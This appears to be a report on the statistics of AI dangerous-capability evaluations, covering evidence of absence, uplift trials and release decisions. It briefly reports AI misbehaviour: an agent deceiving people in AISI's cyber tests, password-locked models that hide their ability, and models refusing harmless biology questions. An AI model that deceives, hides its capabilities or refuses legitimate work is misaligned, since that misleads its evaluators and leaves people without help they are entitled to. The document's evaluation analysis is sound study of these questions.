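minimum rate = ln F / [N × (1 − r)],

where N is the maximum number of trials and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the worrying one. To halve the odds when r is one half, the minimum is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that boundary, no feasible benchmark can provide even this much evidence of absence, however varied its prompts.

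The boundary is less fixed than it sounds. If the alternative is that the model never produces the harm, r is 0 and the minimum falls to 0.7 in 100,000. A worrying rate of 1 in 100,000 is then just above this minimum and needs 69,315 trials. The limit on trials also depends partly on money. At the average of $10 a run that AISI reported for its hacking tasks, 100,000 runs would cost $1 million, which a large developer could afford. Writing 100,000 genuinely different tasks would probably be harder.

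Evaluators can also change what they count, which affects the measured rate. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will count more answers as harmful. In a cyberattack test, evaluators could count completed steps as well as completed attacks. Suppose a model that could occasionally finish the attack would complete the first step in 1 trial out of 100. A few hundred trials with no completed first step would then be evidence that the tested model can't finish the attack, but only if every successful attack has to include that step.

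Kaur doesn't claim that any particular chemical, biological or nuclear risk lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough. For any risk that does, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of a larger benchmark. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive methods, which learn from earlier attempts, could find rare harms with fewer trials than the formula implies.

The analysis compares a worrying rate of harmful answers, 1%, with a lower rate of 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with one harmful answer still favours the lower rate, though a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence. A model at 1% would produce about five harmful answers in 520 trials, and a model at 0.5% between two and three, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. This makes sense for comparing two rates of misbehaviour, but for a capability such as designing a pathogen, a single genuine success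 would show that the model can do it.

### When the prompts resemble one another

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts may provide much less information than 520 independent trials. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

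where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153.

At a harm rate of 1%, 520 independent prompts would miss the harm only 0.5% of the time, while 153 would miss it about 21% of the time. Kaur cautions that the shortcut behind the 21% figure is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate differ between families of prompts and gives about 8% for the same case. The shortcut overstates the chance of a miss here, but both figures exceed the 5% limit that AdvBench seemed to meet easily.

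A related confusion arises when a developer samples several answers to each prompt. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported problems on 4 of 328 prompts, but testers had collected five answers to each. Kaur points out that a reader can estimate how many prompts cause problems, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers matters more to users, because answers are what they receive.

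### Failing under every method

Kaur makes a much stronger claim about whether a model can produce a harmful output "under any elicitation procedure". On this question, Kaur says a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever *n* is", because harmful outputs are so rare that a capable model is almost as likely to give a clean result as an incapable one.

That can't be right for every n. If an incapable model never succeeds and a capable one succeeds on 1 trial in 1,000, the likelihood ratio after n failures is 0.999ⁿ. After 520 trials it is 0.59, which is weak evidence, but after 5,000 it is 0.007. Kaur's own table of clean-result probabilities contains both numbers. The ratio stays close to 1 only while n times the detection rate is much smaller than 1, as with 520 trials at a rate of 1 in 100,000. In the campaign example, where the detection rate is 0.9, a single failure divides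 the odds by 9.

The phrase "any elicitation procedure" suggests a better argument for the claim. A capable model might respond to some method that the evaluators never tried, and have almost no chance of succeeding with the one they did. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that their method would never work on a capable model, and a 50% detection rate otherwise. If false alarms never happen, the likelihood ratio after n failures is

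0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ.

If the model has the capability, the probability that all ten trials fail is 0.201, and more trials can never bring it below 0.2. Repeating one method can therefore divide the odds that the model has the capability by at most 5. To lower the odds further, the evaluators have to try a method with different weaknesses or find evidence that the first one works on similar models. A null result can thus be evidence that no elicitation method would reveal the capability, but only to the extent that the methods tried would probably have revealed it if it existed.

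Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* why the worst case is hard to test. Testers can estimate a model's average performance by drawing tasks at random, however the model works internally. But a claim that *no* input will bring out a behaviour covers every possible input, and the model might show that behaviour only on a few that nobody tried. If there are about a million possible inputs and 10 of them unlock an ability, 10,000 random tests have about a 9% chance of hitting one. The number of possible real prompts is far larger.

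The impossibility result concerns black-box testing, where evaluators see only inputs and outputs. Even when the model belongs to a limited class of simple circuits, evaluators can't in general rule out a small number of exceptions without an enormous number of queries. To give a guarantee, they need to know something that connects the model's behaviour on different tasks. Fine-tuning can get around the problem for a password-locked model, because it changes the model instead of searching for the password.

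### Starting from "absent" or "present"

In most scientific experiments, the default hypothesis is that there is no effect, and researchers need strong data to reject it. A non-significant result means they failed to reject it. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains to biologists that a conventional p-value can count against the default hypothesis but never for it.

Assuming that a dangerous capability is absent puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects it is present. Suppose a model fails 100 independent trials, and a success rate of 1% would be dangerous. The failures are consistent with the capability being absent, so evaluators who start from that assumption will see the model as safe. Evaluators who start by assuming that the model succeeds at least 1% of the time can't reject their assumption either, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 trials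 about 37% of the time.

Evaluators can start by assuming that a dangerous capability is present without believing that it is, much as a drug researcher assumes that a new drug does nothing while hoping to find that it works.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a claim that the model's true success rate is below a safety threshold, p₀. Evaluators run n independent trials and test whether the number of successes, k, is low enough to support that claim. The test is one-sided because they need to rule out only rates that are too high. For a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, 299 trials are enough if none succeeds. If one succeeds, the evaluators would have needed 473.

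A test with the minimum number of trials will also fail to clear many safe models. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of failing all 299 trials. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Evaluators who want to clear safe models reliably need more trials and a rule that tolerates a few successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a test with 50 trials and no successes supports the claim that the success rate is below 5.8%. If a policy treats 1% as dangerous, that test can't rule out a dangerous rate between 1% and 5.8%.

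The default also affects how to handle many tests at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten capabilities with a threshold of 1%, it raises the requirement from 299 clean trials per capability to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both this correction and the related Simes correction for testing several capabilities together. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, however, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and recommends reporting the uncorrected results as well.

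These recommendations are compatible once the defaults are clear. A correction makes any default harder to reject, so it protects against clearing a dangerous model when the default is "present" and against raising a false alarm when the default is "absent". The correction may be unnecessary if a developer releases a model only after clearing it on all ten tests. A model with just one of the capabilities still has to pass the test for that capability, so the chance of wrongly releasing it is at most 5% without a correction.

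### Stopping early and choosing a margin

Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive. In the sequential probability ratio test, they update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it reaches a limit chosen beforehand. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that, for models that lack the capability, the test can cut the average number of trials by as much as 40% without weakening the guarantees.

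Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with about a 5% risk of error in each direction. A fixed test needs 628 trials and rejects the 1% rate if there are two or fewer successes. A sequential test instead tracks the likelihood ratio of the 1% rate to the 0.1% rate, which starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluators reject the 1% rate if the ratio falls to 1/19 and accept it if the ratio reaches 19. With no successes, they can stop after 326 trials, and one success adds about 255 more. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the fixed test.

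The reduction in trials depends on following the stopping rule. Evaluators who stop whenever the results look good lose the guarantee. Models with success rates between the two chosen values also tend to need more trials.

Stopping early is less practical in an uplift trial that trains dozens of people at the same time. Researchers instead need to work out how large a benefit they could have missed. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, so it serves as the detection rate. *Replication of null results* notes that a study with 80% power will miss the assumed effect 20% of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, a null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. The ratio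 is then 0.053, so a null result counts four times as strongly against the effect.

Under the framework, researchers should also follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect larger than a margin set in advance. A rough calculation from the numbers who finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues puts the 95% upper limit on the benefit of AI models at about 5 percentage points. If regulators had decided beforehand that only a gain of at least 10 points mattered, the trial would be good evidence against a gain that large. If a gain of 3 points mattered, the trial would be inconclusive, even though fewer people succeeded with AI than without.

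Choosing a default is partly a policy decision. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulators act can make that evidence harder to gather. If the default is "absent" and nobody has to pay for testing, an untested model is still treated as lacking the capability. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) put the burden of proof on developers, who must show a large margin of safety before relying on an inability argument. They accept that it is hard to rule out all danger even from GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, because later tools might make it more capable.

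Assuming by default that a capability is present can therefore require a lot of testing for models that hardly anyone thinks are dangerous. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the likelihood ratio, which requires no default. A regulator and a developer can then each combine the same ratio with their own starting odds and view of how harmful a mistake would be.

### Testing a capability that keeps rising

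All these calculations treat the capability as fixed, but developers release new models every few months. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how a series of tests can miss a danger or find it late. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and set an alarm threshold at 5. The tests for each part of the scale have a sensitivity, the rate at which they detect what a model can do. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test has detected.

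The tests in this model never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is

exp(−S),

where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. This is the continuous version of multiplying (1 − d) for each failed test.

Bova and colleagues compare a well-funded set of tests with one that is a quarter as sensitive. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per level of danger. By the time models reach level 10, there is an 8% chance, exp(−2.5), that the weaker tests have missed the crossing. When they detect it, they do so 1.5 levels late on average, compared with 0.5 for the stronger tests.

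If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to write harder tests, the stronger set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set about 40%. The weaker set's average delay falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out crossings it never detects. A developer that reported only the average delay could make a worse testing programme look better.

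Evaluators who concentrate their tests beyond the threshold may eventually detect that models have crossed it, but they get little warning as models approach it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the best current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a developer that invests heavily in testing at first and then cuts back under competitive pressure. The early estimates are good, which could encourage false confidence just before models become too capable for the tests to measure.

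The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that the sensitivities of real evaluations are hard to work out. Real dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale, since a model might be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. Shah and colleagues observe that evaluators can't run tests constantly, so the time between tests adds a further delay.

Another assumption of the model is that repeating an unchanged test gives no new information about a level of danger the test has already covered. If a test missed an ability in last year's AI model because its questions were flawed, it will miss the same ability in this year's. A long record of AI models failing one test may therefore be much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

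## What a passed test shows, and how the supposition can be false

A model that fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge probably can't teach a beginner to make a virus, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Luca Righetti, who later helped run the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, pointed out this asymmetry in 2024. Each time models passed a test, people could reasonably object that the real task was harder, and evaluators would write a harder test. Righetti worried that models might pass every test available while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures.

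### Easy tests and hard tests

For a passed test,

likelihood ratio = d / f,

where d and f are again the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. An easy test catches nearly every dangerous model, but many harmless models pass it too. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model could coach a beginner through making a virus. They can give it an easy test, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, or a hard one, with rates of 30% and 1%. Their estimate afterwards would be:

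| Result | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 0.3% | 7% |
| The model passes | 15% | 77% |

Failing the easy test is very strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has it. The hard test gives strong evidence when a model passes and weak evidence when it fails. Suppose 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass a test, so a dangerous model is 8 times as likely to pass. Cutting the harmless models' pass rate to 1% would raise that ratio to 80, while getting every dangerous model to pass would raise it only to 10. Evaluators who want a pass to justify action with serious drawbacks therefore need tasks that harmless models almost never complete.

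Righetti suggested working backwards from a test that would convince most sceptics. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have AI mentors, and the other half would have only the internet. The participants would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves.

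One objection is that complete beginners are the wrong people to test. Some students learn to use a pipette at school, many people have science degrees, and an attacker could pay someone to teach the basic techniques under a pretext. If the need for manual skill is such a weak barrier, a model could be dangerous well before it passes Righetti's test. Another suggestion is to use several tests, each matched to a different degree of danger, so that passing an easy one leads to cheap precautions. This seems compatible with Righetti's proposal, which concerns the evidence needed for expensive ones. A further difficulty is that if both groups succeed, the danger would be serious, but restricting AI models would do little to reduce it.

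Harder tests have appeared since. LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology questions, included multi-step problems in molecular cloning, which involves joining pieces of DNA and copying the result in bacteria. After models surpassed human scores on these, *LABBench2* (2026) replaced them with tasks that require a complete cloning design, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step of the protocol. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which also tests complete designs, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It passed 27.0% of the protocol-writing tasks and failed to solve 14 of the 50 even with ten attempts at each. It more often skipped a check that an experienced biologist would routinely make than lacked basic knowledge, which was rare.

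OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, because the images in scientific papers tend to be cleaner than what people see in the lab. None of these written tests involves a person trying to carry out the work, so Righetti's question about beginners remains open even if a model passes them all.

### Four ways the supposition can be false

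Suppose a model scores 60% on troubleshooting questions, and evaluators conclude that it could help a novice finish a dangerous experiment. They might be wrong because the model lacks the ability, the score reflects something else, other obstacles would still stop the novice, or "troubleshooting" isn't a single ability.

A model that lacks the ability can pass by luck or because of lenient marking. If a model's true success rate were 33%, it would reach the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions about one time in five, even if the questions were independent. Repeating the test with new questions would usually reveal a lucky pass. If the supposition is false, evaluators who made it only to design the test lose the money they spent on the test, which can be considerable. In a follow-up for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti put the cost of the trial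 by Hong and colleagues at $1.9 million, plus more than a year's work by a team of four. Evaluators who also acted on the supposition pay for the precautions as well.

A score can also reflect recall or leaked answers. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. Question format can also affect scores. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. People who couldn't recall the name can easily pick it from the list, so a multiple-choice score may overstate what a model could tell a novice who doesn't know the options.

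Recall is harder to identify when a model has learned from a lot of related data. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that recent successes at predicting protein structures come from memory. Tu (2026) tested a different skill in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, predicting the next building block in a protein's sequence. The latest Claude models could do this for little-studied proteins but not for shuffled versions of them. They could also do it for 56 proteins that were first published in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no close relatives among earlier proteins. The models can't have memorised those sequences, so they must have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins.

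If a model's score comes from memory, it should drop on unpublished questions. Mistaking recall for ability leads developers to restrict a model for an ability it doesn't have, and it also spoils the test for later models. But recall can still be harmful, because a known procedure is just as useful to an attacker whether the model remembers it or works it out. Recall makes a pass misleading mainly when the attacker would face problems that nobody has written about.

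When a model has the ability but other barriers prevent the harm, its score holds up on new questions, yet novices who use the model do no better in practice. Batalis notes that finding an error someone has added to a published protocol is not direct evidence of being able to help a user whose experiment has failed. TroubleshootingBench narrows this gap by using unpublished procedures and describing the failure. Still, an expert decides which details the question includes, and a novice might leave out the one that matters.

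Scientists face some of the same barriers. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. A developer that overlooks such barriers may restrict a model whose help makes no practical difference. But the barriers can disappear without any change to the model, for instance if the attacker finds a trained accomplice, so a finding of "able but harmless" is less durable than a finding that the model lacks the ability.

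Finally, the label may cover several abilities. The model might solve 90% of problems with growing cells and 30% of problems with assembling DNA, so the 60% average would describe neither ability. Large, stable differences between tasks that share a label would be a sign of this. A developer that treated "troubleshooting" as one ability and restricted all of it would block harmless help with some kinds of work, and one that relied on the average might overlook a dangerous strength.

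"Uplift", the usual word for the help people get from a model, has this problem too. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, AISI for the help a model might give bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. Two studies can therefore both report uplift after measuring different things.

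### Novices at the bench

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to find out whether skill on written tests turns into help with physical work. The participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks made up the core sequence.

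Participants received no protocols and no teaching in the techniques. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

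In the main result, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, which worked without AI models. This result is very uncertain, since the ratio between the rates is 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

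The secondary results tend to favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 64 people in each group who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes people after random assignment. The researchers also compared four tasks individually. Even if AI made no difference to any of them, and the results were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one reaching the usual 5% significance level.

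The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and people with AI models were ahead at 21 of them. The steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

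Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, didn't do significantly better at growing cells.

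The models scored far better on written tests in the same period. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The results look less impressive as the tasks get closer to physical work:

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on the Virology Capabilities Test | A model answers written troubleshooting questions | o3 beat 94% of experts |
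| AISI | Non-experts write a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol with AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices complete the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

An odds ratio can make a change look bigger than it is. If 20% of people wrote a feasible protocol with the internet alone, AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% did with AI, which is 2.7 times as many. The result from Zhang and colleagues also starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, gives accuracies of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Even so, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

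Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Some of the models' ability was therefore lost before any lab work began, because the novices didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. Hong and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own result. A beginner may follow bad advice for days when an expert could spot the mistake and ask a better question.

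The models' advice caused some of the failures. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. By the corrected count from Rodriguez and colleagues, 41% of the people who had used a workable approach succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. Those people may have been more able than the rest, so 41% could be too high for novices in general. But the correction means that the models' lack of ability, rather than other barriers, explains part of the failure. This changes the forecast, because better models will fix wrong advice about DNA fragments sooner than they will make up for a participant's poor manual skills.

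The trial therefore shows that models available in the summer of 2025 didn't greatly help these novices finish this work in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against using it as a worst-case estimate. More skilled users or better tools would increase the benefit. But the trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be additional obstacles for an attacker.

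### Other uplift trials

Some later results suggest that models help more, though none repeats the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026. In December 2025, AISI reported from its internal studies that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That statement doesn't give the success rate of people without a model, which matters because over half of the internet group in the trial by Hong and colleagues grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder for them. Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 also found notable help with planning to acquire a biological weapon, but trials of that kind have often been very small.

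*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot at Los Alamos in which no more than ten participants tried to insert DNA into bacteria and get them to produce a small protein. A study that size can reveal faults in the design, but it could detect only a very large effect.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that AI had mostly insignificant effects on completing an entire attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so, as in the laboratory trial, a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

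The clearest recent speed-up was in AI research, not biology or hacking. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used an AI model, so the pilot measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of having a model at all. A similar comparison in biology could show whether newer models help novices more than those of 2025 did.

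Even a clear pass on a repeat of the laboratory trial wouldn't translate directly into harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would imply if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected a lack of motive or materials, and other obstacles, to limit the increase, although a doubling would still be serious.

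### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size scored 6.72. Both could write believable text, so withholding the largest model had kept back only a little of that ability. Two computer science graduates had also released their own replica of the full model in August, so the delay gave limited protection.

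GPT-2 seems to be mainly a case where the ability was real but the harm didn't follow. People who wanted to spread false stories could already write them, and GPT-2's output often needed editing. The fear had some basis, but it was early. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its much stronger models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience from using them.

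The lack of misuse in 2019 doesn't show that the staged release of GPT-2 was a mistake. The staged release may have helped prevent misuse, though nobody can test that now. The precaution had few drawbacks, and it gave researchers time to study how well people and software could detect the model's text. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of it. But critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and people who doubt warnings about newer models still bring up GPT-2. OpenAI would have been less exposed to this criticism if it had said beforehand which findings would lead it to release the model sooner.

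### Finding what one expects

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that researchers worried about AI may over-interpret what they see. They compare studies of "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language.

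Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim to use sign language and at first thought that Nim was making sentences. After studying videotapes of Nim, he concluded that the chimpanzee was largely imitating signs his teachers had just made. Researchers can make a similar mistake in an AI test if their prompt practically instructs the model to misbehave and they then describe the result as the model's own plan.

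The charge applies less to dangerous capabilities than to scheming. To show that a model schemes, researchers have to interpret its reasons, whereas in a hacking challenge they only have to check whether it found a particular string of characters. A single success is also stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it tends to do it. And bias can also work against finding dangerous capabilities, since a developer with a product to release has a reason not to find them.

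The laboratory trial is good evidence that researchers can expect an effect without producing one. Its designers planned the trial on the assumption that AI would more than double the completion rate, but they reported no significant benefit. AISI's cyber tests of July 2026 also remove part of the doubt about scheming, because an agent tried to deceive real people although the evaluators hadn't planned for it. That doesn't fix the flaws in the earlier studies' methods, and the critics' point remains strong wherever somebody has to judge whether an answer is "dangerous" or a protocol "feasible".

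Other sciences have several standard remedies. One is the negative control, which would have helped with Nim. Tu's shuffled proteins are a good example from AI. If the models had predicted the shuffled sequences as well as the real ones, something other than knowledge of proteins would have explained their success. For troubleshooting, evaluators could include procedures with no planted error. A model that confidently reports finding errors in those would deserve less credit for finding the planted ones.

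Preregistration, in which researchers publish their main question and methods in advance, stops them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began. They later lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials supplied had made that figure unrealistic. They made this change before anyone doing the analysis knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one group.

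Blinded scoring protected the rest of the trial in the same way. Participants submitted samples under code names. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff tested those from both groups together. Participants knew whether they had AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem and acknowledge that participants' expectations may have influenced their performance.

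Some ways of reducing false alarms make misses more likely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This requires about 60% more participants in a standard two-sided comparison with a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers can't recruit them, they will miss more real effects. The guidelines also emphasise reporting the size of an effect and its uncertainty. This is more useful here, because a regulator might want to act on a likely benefit to attackers even when the evidence falls well short of the 0.005 threshold.

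### The price of each mistake

Needless refusals are the most visible harm from false alarms. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (November 2026) reported how often models answer harmless biology questions and refuse hazardous ones. One Anthropic model had answered only about 37% of the harmless questions before early November, when the rate rose to 57%. Some of those questions are borderline risky, but even at 57%, a biologist would often have to look elsewhere for an answer.

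Someone refused by one model may easily find another that will answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a chemical method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An open model from DeepSeek answered for five cents, and a molecular biologist graded the answer at 85%. This was one question with one grader, but it shows how a refusal can inconvenience a legitimate user without keeping the information from anyone else. Refusals protect more where open models can't yet give the same help.

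False alarms can also delay useful products and make people less willing to believe the next warning. In the earlier example of 100 models, the test produced 9 false alarms and 2 misses. The misses would do more harm in total if each did more than 4.5 times as much harm as the average false alarm. A miss could easily do thousands of times as much harm if the model can help make a pandemic virus, but it might not do even 4.5 times as much if the model only writes slightly better spam.

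How easily a developer can correct the mistake also matters. A developer can loosen an overcautious filter within days, but can't recall an open model that people have already copied. Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because early use helps them reduce needless refusals. This reduces the harm from false alarms without making misses more likely, which a stricter standard of proof can't do. Retesting a model on unpublished questions after a worrying score has a similar advantage, since the developer can keep its precautions in place during the weeks the retest takes.

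## How results guide deployment decisions

Whether a developer should release a model depends on the test score, how likely the dangerous capability seemed before the test, and how much harm would come from releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one.

### A rule for releasing or waiting

Take a developer with two options, releasing a model now or holding it back. Holding back a harmless model causes a needless delay, which can count as a cost of 1. Releasing a dangerous one has a cost of L, so L is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a needless delay. If P is the probability, after the test, that the model has the capability, releasing has an expected cost of P × L and waiting has an expected cost of 1 − P. The developer should release the model if

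P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L.

The left side is the odds after the test, which equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The rule is therefore to release if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

The table applies this to three cases. The last two columns give the number of independent failed campaigns the developer would need, first with a good method (90% detection rate) and then with a poor one (20%). Both methods have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

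| L | Prior odds | Highest acceptable likelihood ratio | Failures needed, good method | Failures needed, poor method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 to 99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 99 | 0.0099 | 3 | 40 |

In the second case, the developer could almost release the model untested, so nearly any failure to show the capability is enough to justify release. In the third, the capability is just as unlikely, but missing it would be so harmful that the developer needs about as much evidence as someone who started at even odds with L at 100.

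Belief in the capability affects the decision through the prior odds. Two colleagues might both set L at 100 and agree that one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The one who started at even odds would hold the model back, and the one who started at 1 to 99 would release it. They can work out that two more failed campaigns would lead them both to release it. Even after one failed campaign, they don't need to agree on an exact prior. The developer should release the model if the prior probability was below about 8%, so they only need to agree on whether it was.

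People can also dispute L, partly because a delay mostly hurts the developer, while a pandemic would mostly hurt the public. If the true L is 10,000 but the developer counts only 1% of the harm, it will act as if L were 100. At odds of 1 to 99, it would then accept one failed campaign as enough instead of three. This is a reason for people outside the developer to have a say in the decision, even if they trust its tests completely.

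As a third option, developers can usually release the model with stronger safeguards. Suppose these cost a twentieth as much as a delay and prevent 90% of the harm, and L is 100. Safeguards are then worth adding once the probability of the capability exceeds about 1 in 1,800, and holding the model back becomes better only above about 8.6%. Inexpensive, effective safeguards can therefore be worth adding even when the model probably lacks the capability.

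### Ruling a capability in or out

Some policies require action, such as extra safeguards, when tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, and others require it unless tests have ruled the capability out. These policies differ when test results are inconclusive. If "shown" means a probability of at least 95% and "ruled out" means at most 5%, a model with a 50% probability of having the capability gets extra safeguards only under the second kind of policy.

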